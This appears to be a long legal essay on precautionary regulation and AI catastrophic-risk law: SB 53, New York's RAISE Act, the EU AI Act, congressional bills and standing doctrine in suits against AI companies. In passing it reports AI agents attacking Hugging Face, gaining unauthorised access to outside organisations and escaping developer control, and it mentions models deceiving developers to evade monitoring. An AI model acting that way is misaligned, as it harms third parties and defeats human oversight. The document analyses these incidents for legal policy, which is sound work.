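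Justice Douglas, who later voted to stop the Amchitka nuclear test, dissented. He warned that once the company had spent millions on construction, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". A licence protects the public best if officials can refuse it before the company has spent most of the money. The commission licensed the reactor in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the core melted, though hardly any radiation escaped.

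The burden of proof can also harm patients, who may die while the FDA waits for data on a drug that works. Regulators notice these deaths less than deaths from a drug they approved, which gives them a reason to be too cautious.

### Precaution in European law

European law turns the idea behind these statutes into a general rule, the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU environmental policy to be "based on the precautionary principle" but does not define the term, so judges have had to define it.

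They did so most fully in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers fed animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, leaving doctors without an important group of drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned the product anyway in December 1998, and Pfizer, its only manufacturer, sued.

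The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. EU institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, and they need not follow their scientific advisers if they can give reasons of comparable scientific quality. But they need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, with enough evidence to show that the risk is more than "purely hypothetical". The Council had such evidence, because scientists understood how resistance spreads and disagreed mainly about how often it reached people. Germany's constitutional court later made much the same distinction when it rejected a complaint about a feared "atto-quasar" at CERN.

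Judges also check whether officials considered the consequences of precautionary measures. In May 2018 the EU's General Court upheld restrictions on three insecticides that may harm bees. On the same day, in *BASF Agro v Commission*, it struck down most of the restrictions on another, fipronil, because the European Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it.

### Sunstein's objection

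The Rio Declaration contains a weak precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not excuse inaction, but officials may still decide that a precaution costs too much. A strong principle requires precaution until somebody proves the activity safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this by providing that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.

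Few people object to the weak version of the precautionary principle, since people already guard against uncertain harms, for example by buying fire insurance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version is incoherent. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against unproven risks would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Banning a new drug might lead to the deaths of patients it would have cured, and banning nuclear power might lead utilities to burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They fear vivid or unfamiliar risks more than routine ones, and they fear losing what they have more than missing a benefit.

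Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A serious reactor accident could also have killed people, so anyone defending the closures as a precaution has to count both the risk of an accident and the risk from pollution.

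Sunstein's objection applies to rules that make officials consider the risks on only one side. It does not defeat licensing, because a licensing law can specify which risks officials must compare. The FDA, for example, approves dangerous cancer drugs when the disease is worse.

One reply is to keep the strong principle for catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself accepts a version of this in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposes conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst case:

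- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- People care relatively little about what they would gain above the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.

He adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which does much the same job as the *Pfizer* court's ban on hypothetical risks.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy person might think a new technology offers little worth gambling for, but someone whose child is dying of a disease it might cure would not. Banning a technology and allowing it can also both risk catastrophe, as when a ban on risky virus research prevents a laboratory leak but delays a vaccine for the next pandemic. Limiting the principle to catastrophes does not settle such a case, so officials would still have to compare the probabilities.

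The argument from irreversibility is stronger because it can justify delay even when officials try to count every cost. Scientists can run an experiment later, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. Suppose an experiment carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $50 trillion loss, an expected loss of $5 billion, and a year's delay would cost $2 billion in lost benefits. If a year of research has a 50% chance of finding and removing the danger, waiting saves $2.5 billion on average and is worthwhile. If the chance is only 10%, waiting saves $0.5 billion on average and is not worthwhile. A delay is therefore easiest to justify when officials can name what they expect to learn from it.

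## Laws on catastrophic risk from AI

No American law on frontier AI yet lets an official order such a delay. California's statute on catastrophic risk, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing, and New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The European Union's AI Act includes a power to take a model off the market, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Several proposals put to Congress in 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous model, and they differ mainly in what officials would have to prove and to whom.

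### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first US safety law for frontier AI. SB 53 lacks two provisions of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general ask for an injunction.

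The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as SB 53 is formally called, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

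- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These numbers fix the size of the harm (L in the Hand formula) but not its probability (P). For probability, the statute uses the word "material", which does not settle whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster counts. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up gradually. A thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would total $2 billion without meeting the definition.

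The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies have these duties, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, and follow it. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally.

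Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under that heading. (The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.)

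California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The law does not let anyone halt a training run or a release on the ground that it is dangerous, and a developer that reports a grave risk may proceed if its own framework allows it. The attorney general might argue that violating SB 53 is an unlawful business practice, which a court can enjoin under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but the court would then be enforcing a standard that the developer wrote for itself.

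### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first passed, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the ban with duties close to California's.

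The final version of New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to write rules. Those rules could require more detailed reports as the technology changes. The office could not use them to give itself the power to stop models, because an agency has only the powers the legislature grants it.

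### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena (2026), *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the Office may demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

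Under Article 93, those measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not set that condition for a withdrawal, but EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a withdrawal on weaker evidence would be hard to defend. Following *Pfizer*, the antibiotics case, the Commission would have to show that the risk was more than hypothetical, but not that harm was probable.

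The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic both received one. Euronews reported that the Office was asking about two incidents, the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations (cited in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning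 both companies, a much milder step than withdrawing a model.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), sets out the argument that it does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a "provider" is somebody who places a model on the market. A model that escapes from an internal test may therefore fall outside the Act, however dangerous it is.

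The best argument that the EU AI Act's duties begin before a model's release is in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the duties began only on release. But a court could give the word some effect and still tie the duties to release, by holding that a provider must review how it developed a model once it decides to sell it. On that reading, the duties would not cover a model that the company never releases.

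The Office may be able to avoid the question for now. Both companies sell other models in Europe, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the requests concern security, external evaluation and monitoring, which are all relevant to the models already on sale. The dispute would matter more if officials wanted to stop a test. Even if the Act applied, the Commission could not use its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, on a model that was not yet on the market.

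### Proposals in Congress

The main bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

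The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's. Read literally, this requires only that the risk be imminent, which is much easier to show than imminent harm. A model with a 2% chance of killing thousands of people next year poses a material risk today. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires that the injury itself be likely. A cautious judge might still read "imminent" in the older way, but Congress could prevent that by stating that the harm need not be probable.

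The penalties are also larger than California's. A company that defied a 90-day order for all 90 days could owe $10 million a day, or $900 million in total, and wilful violations would be crimes.

Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give similar emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers would also have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). They would need that ability to comply with an order to stop.

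Anthropic has drafted a weaker alternative, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order blocking a model.

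Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone, which is H₁ in Posner's formula. The draft mentions only H₂, the harm from an order. A judge would be unlikely to overlook H₁, since it is the subject of the petition, but the wording does favour the developer.

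Time is a bigger problem. The judges in the Amchitka case ran out of time after ten weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. A court can issue a temporary order within hours, but only if officials already have evidence that a judge with no background in AI will accept.

Anthropic has a reason to prefer a judge. Hashim calls the company the target of "a capricious executive branch", and an official who can suspend a company's main product on a preliminary finding could use that power against a firm he dislikes. The FRONTIER Act provides a hearing as a safeguard, but the developer may get it only after the order takes effect. Anthropic has said it will rewrite some of the draft, though mainly the part that overrides state law.

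Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

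Under this bill, a prosecutor would not have to prove any probability of disaster, because the ban depends on what a system can do. But the bill's definition also covers a system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach human level, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale fit that definition. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

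Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models. The reviews give officials no power to fine a developer that declines one or to stop a model that does badly.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove what | Available order |
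|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | A breach of a reporting duty or of the developer's own framework | A court, if the attorney general sues | The state must prove the breach | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A similar breach | New York's authorities and courts | The state must prove the breach | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
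| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | A breach of duty or a systemic risk | The European Commission, subject to review by EU courts | The Commission must justify the measure | Safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review | The Secretary must justify the order | Suspension of development, deployment or internal use for 45 or 90 days |
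| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the numerical threshold | A federal court | The Commerce Department must persuade the judge | A block on release or use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Human-level or disempowering capability; for other advanced AI, lack of approval | Courts for violations; a new agency for approvals | Prosecutors must prove a violation; developers must pass the agency's review | Prohibition, pause, refusal of approval, destruction of the system |

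### Disclosure first or approval first

Supporters of disclosure rules argue that governments have to understand a danger before they can control it. In support of SB 53, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that to track and respond to the risks, governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they assess the dangers. The reports could also supply evidence for stronger action later. Under the Benzene decision, an agency may have to show a significant risk, which it cannot do if only the companies hold the data. Disclosure rules also do less damage than bans when they are badly designed.

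The objection to disclosure is that a company can describe a danger accurately and then create it. Martino Lena points out that providers also still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. If a developer sets its danger threshold just above its newest model's score, officials may learn very little from a truthful report. Disclosure is much more useful when somebody has the power to act on it, which is the best argument for combining it with an emergency power, as the FRONTIER Act does.

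An emergency power still depends on officials noticing the danger in time. OpenAI itself missed the July attack while it was happening, and a regulator would probably have known even less. Prior approval doesn't require officials to spot an emerging danger, because the developer must first show that its model is safe. The same rule kept thalidomide off the American market.

Drug regulators know roughly what good evidence about a drug looks like, but AI researchers have no accepted test that shows a highly capable model is safe. A licensing agency might therefore refuse almost everything, or approve models based on tests that miss the danger. A licence based on such tests could make matters worse, since a developer might use it as a defence to a nuisance claim. A rule that required approval only before deployment would also not have stopped the models that attacked Hugging Face, because they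 were still in testing. Nuclear regulators require one permission to build a reactor and another to run it, and an AI licence would similarly have to cover training and testing.

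## Who may sue, and what a court may decide

No US agency licenses AI training runs. An American who thinks a run endangers everyone can ask a judge to stop it, but several rules may end the case before anyone testifies about AI. In federal court, the plaintiff must first prove standing. The developer can then argue that the dispute belongs to Congress, that an order would violate its freedom of speech, or that judges should not settle scientific controversies.

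### The federal standing test

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must show three things:

1. *Injury.* She has suffered a concrete harm that affects her personally, or will suffer one imminently.
2. *Causation.* The defendant's conduct is responsible for that harm.
3. *Redress.* A ruling in her favour would probably prevent or repair it.

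A pedestrian with a broken leg can easily meet this test against the driver who hit her. Someone who fears human extinction has trouble with every part of it. The harm has not happened, and it threatens her no more than anyone else. Several companies contribute to the danger, and an order against one would not stop the others.

In *Clapper v Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to watch, but they could not prove that anyone had listened to them. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' injury depended on guesses about what officials and judges would do. Some plaintiffs had spent money flying abroad to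 talk in person, but the Court refused to count that expense, because otherwise anyone could create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they feared. But it conceded in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough.

In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. It had sent false reports about only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members to businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages because nobody outside the company had seen their files. But the majority added that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". That distinction helps people who fear a catastrophe, since they want an injunction rather than damages, but they still have to show that the risk is imminent.

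A widely shared harm can be grounds to sue if it is concrete. In *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007), the state wanted EPA to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. Rising seas threaten coasts everywhere, but Massachusetts owned much of its own shoreline and had already lost some of it. The Court accepted this injury by five votes to four, and wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". It also held that a remedy need only slow the damage, although American vehicles produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. A plaintiff suing over AI risk would want to rely on both points, but a private citizen suing an AI company lacks two advantages that Massachusetts had. Congress had given people a right to challenge EPA's decisions, and the Court showed Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state.

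Large organisations have sometimes gained standing because a small risk to each member adds up across the membership. In *NRDC v EPA* (2006), an environmental group objected to the use of a pesticide that thins the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had almost 500,000 members, so about two or three of them could be expected to develop the disease as a result.

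500,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.5 expected cases.

If the illnesses are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one member falls ill, and the federal appeals court in Washington let the group sue. A 1-in-200,000 chance of human extinction also means 2.5 expected deaths among the members, but the chance that any member dies is still only 1 in 200,000, because they would all die together. A judge looking for one probable victim will therefore accept the pesticide case and reject the extinction case, although the expected number of members harmed is the same and extinction is the worse harm.

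### Hunt v OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court on 6 May 2025, representing himself. He had tried to get AI safety bills through his state legislature, but they failed early. He wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, that it might be too late to act once the harm occurs. He also accused OpenAI of abandoning safety commitments, including a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to research on controlling very capable systems.

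Hunt's amended complaint against OpenAI made five claims: public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design, and a claim under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which obliges the state to protect natural resources. He asked for an injunction keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show it had "comprehensive safety measures". OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that Hunt was raising policy questions, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

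On 17 September 2025, Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) after going through each part of the standing test. Hunt had alleged that AI could disrupt professional jobs and tourism, misrepresent Hawaiian culture and spread misinformation. Otake quoted eight of these allegations and italicized the words "could", "may", "might" and "potential". She held that such harms were too speculative under *Clapper* and too vague to be concrete, and that Hunt had not shown they would affect him differently from other residents. Hunt offered his expertise in AI safety as a personal stake, but federal courts have long held that knowing a lot about a danger does not give someone standing to sue over it.

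He also failed to show that the court could redress the alleged harm, because other companies could go on offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v EPA* to argue that partial relief is enough, but Otake answered that Congress had given him no comparable right to sue. She quoted a California judge's statement that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", made to the plaintiffs in an earlier case against OpenAI.

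Otake rejected the public trust claim for good because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies. She let Hunt rewrite the other four claims by 8 October. He filed a new version and asked the court to restrain the use of AI in Hawaii, and on 9 October she ordered OpenAI to respond, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

Some weaknesses were particular to Hunt's complaint. Many of the harms he listed were economic or cultural, and he sued before OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone. The order he proposed also would not have addressed the largest danger, because OpenAI could have kept its products out of Hawaii and trained the same models in California. Since the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face could probably show a past injury, a clear cause and a real risk of repetition. But a plaintiff whom no AI system has harmed would still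 face the same objection as Hunt. A federal appeals court had rejected one of the collider suits for much the same reason.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

Article III does not bind state courts. Hunt had argued that Hawaii's own judges accept technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue as a basis for standing, and Otake replied that federal courts are stricter. Hunt might have got further in state court, though he would still have had to prove a nuisance or a defective product.

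California's Unfair Competition Law is attractive to campaigners because it "borrows" other laws. A plaintiff can ask for an injunction against a business practice that violates almost any statute, even one that gives private citizens no right to sue. Until 2004 the plaintiff didn't need to have suffered any injury, so Stop Youth Addiction could sue shops that sold cigarettes to children. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The attorney general is exempt from this requirement.

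The loss can be small. In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients to out-of-network doctors. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding. The California Supreme Court held that this time could count as a loss of money or property if the organisation diverted it to protect an existing mission and not just to prepare a lawsuit.

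A federal court would probably not accept such a loss as grounds for standing. In *FDA v Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to study and oppose the defendant's actions. The same staff hours may therefore give an organisation standing in a state court in San Francisco but not in the federal court nearby. A company that moves such a case to federal court gains little if the plaintiffs lack standing there, because the federal judge must normally send the case back instead of dismissing it.

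### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits used this route. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

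- recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI;
- work towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deployment of advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe;
- deployment of AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- deployment of AI that can slip out of its developer's control.

No statute forbids the first two. The nonprofits bring no separate nuisance claim, but they argue that the practices create a public nuisance, which would make them unlawful business practices. Reuters reports that they rely on both past incidents and future harm. Arguing nuisance in this way may also get them around the rule that a private plaintiff needs a special injury to sue over a public nuisance. The companies will surely object that plaintiffs should not be able to avoid that rule by renaming the claim. The nonprofits can answer that the court in the tobacco case allowed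 a similar manoeuvre, and that Proposition 64 provides a substitute safeguard by requiring plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable claims to have suffered its own loss by shifting resources from other work to AI risks. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) attributes this claim to the nonprofits generally. It is a respectable argument for standing under the *Aetna* ruling. The companies can ask what each group's mission was before it took up AI, which planned project it gave up, and how much of the money went into preparing the lawsuit. The Alliance for Secure AI may struggle to name a project it gave up, since it exists to work on AI. But a court can usually hear a request for an injunction if one plaintiff has standing, so Irreplaceable's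 financial records may matter most.

The nonprofits want two orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than the best it had when the nonprofits sued. The other would stop the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones without human control. Neither order would require the companies to withdraw their current products.

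The nonprofits' best evidence does not support these orders very well. The incidents at the start of the complaint, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, all involve agents from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about Google, Meta or SpaceX. They also support the claims about hacking and escape more than the claims about superintelligence. A judge who accepted all the nonprofits' allegations about hacking might order better containment but still let the companies build stronger models inside it.

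"More capable" would also be hard to enforce. A new model might write better software but give worse legal advice than the old one, and a change that makes a model follow safety instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. The judge could set a maximum score on specified tests, or limit the computing power used in training. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but engineers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The second order is clearer in principle, but AI systems already help with research, so someone would have to decide when helping becomes directing.

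According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled by 13 November. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters.

### Displacement and preemption

A defendant may argue that Congress has taken the subject away from judges. In *American Electric Power v Connecticut* (2011), several states and New York City asked a federal judge to cap the greenhouse gas emissions of five electricity companies and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. They relied on federal common law, the small body of law that federal judges make themselves. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common law on these emissions. The result would have been the same even if EPA had decided not to regulate them, because Congress had left that decision to the agency.

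Displacement is not an issue in the California suits, because the nonprofits and Bonta rely on state law. The companies would have to argue preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. This normally requires a federal statute or regulation that covers the subject or conflicts with the state's rule, and Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but as EconoTimes notes, it sets no mandatory timetable and no sanction, so it is weak ground for preemption. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. A new federal statute could end the California cases at once, and several drafts before Congress would override at least some state law.

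The federal government can fail the same standing test as Hunt when it sues to block a state's lawsuit. On 30 April 2025 the United States sued to stop Hawaii from taking fossil fuel companies to court over climate change, arguing that the state's suit would raise energy prices and interfere with foreign policy. Hawaii filed its case the next day. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the federal suit in *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026). Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the government failed all three parts of the standing test because its claims of harm were "legal conclusions". A defendant company has an easier task, since it doesn't need standing to raise preemption in its own defence.

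*Suncor Energy v Boulder County* may change the rules. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and Exxon Mobil in 2018 under state nuisance law for the local costs of climate change. Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed in May 2025. The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal, and also asked whether it has jurisdiction this early in the case. A decision would normally come by the summer of 2027.

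The reasoning will matter to AI plaintiffs more than the result. If the justices hold that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims, AI companies will gain little, because no similar act governs AI. A broader ruling that state law cannot govern harms crossing state and national borders would help them a great deal, since one escaped agent entered an Australian government website. The nonprofits would still have a reply. In *International Paper v Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court let people harmed by water pollution sue under the nuisance law of the state where the pollution began. Four of the five companies have their headquarters in California, so California would be regulating its own source of danger. (SpaceX, which is based in Texas, could object more strongly, as could any company that trains its models in another state.)

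### Free speech

American judges almost never forbid a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The best-known exception is *United States v Progressive* (1979), in which the government won a preliminary injunction against a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews.

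Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning is close to Posner's formula, with a very large loss on one side.

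*Progressive* is still a weak precedent. Warren relied on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids communicating certain nuclear secrets and allows injunctions to prevent it. No appeals court ruled on his decision. Six months later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article. Hydrogen bombs did not spread as feared, and critics of the ruling think the information was never much of a secret.

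How far free speech protects AI depends on what an order forbids. An order against publishing a model's weights would be closest to *Progressive*, since courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. Protection for a model's output is less certain. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's words are speech. Training a model inside a data centre communicates nothing to the public, so a ban on training looks more like a rule about dangerous equipment. The companies can reply that people need to build a model before they can speak through it, much as a newspaper needs a press. Even so, courts uphold rules that limit speech incidentally if they serve an important purpose unrelated to the message and go no further than necessary. An order to contain more capable models would meet that last condition more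 easily than a freeze on all of them.

The companies can also challenge disclosure laws on free speech grounds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) is a brief in that case from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit whose lawyers also represent the plaintiffs in the suit against the five companies. LASST expects the ruling to directly affect SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If xAI wins broadly, future plaintiffs could lose some of the reports they would need as evidence.

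### Disputed science

Judges often say they are the wrong people to decide such questions. In *American Electric Power* the Supreme Court pointed out that federal judges "may not commission scientific studies or convene groups of experts for advice", as an agency can. California courts apply a similar doctrine to claims under the Unfair Competition Law. In *Desert Healthcare District v PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court declined to hear a claim that would have involved it in the economics of health insurance. AI companies will probably cite that case early. OpenAI made a related argument against Hunt, that his suit raised a political question for the other branches of government, but Otake did not decide it.

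Judges can, however, appoint experts to help them. The trial judge in *Reserve Mining* appointed experts to look for fibres in human tissue, and California's rules of evidence also allow such appointments. A judge could ask a panel whether a company's containment works without asking it for the probability of extinction. Refusing to rule would in effect favour the company, because it would then carry on and no agency could stop it.

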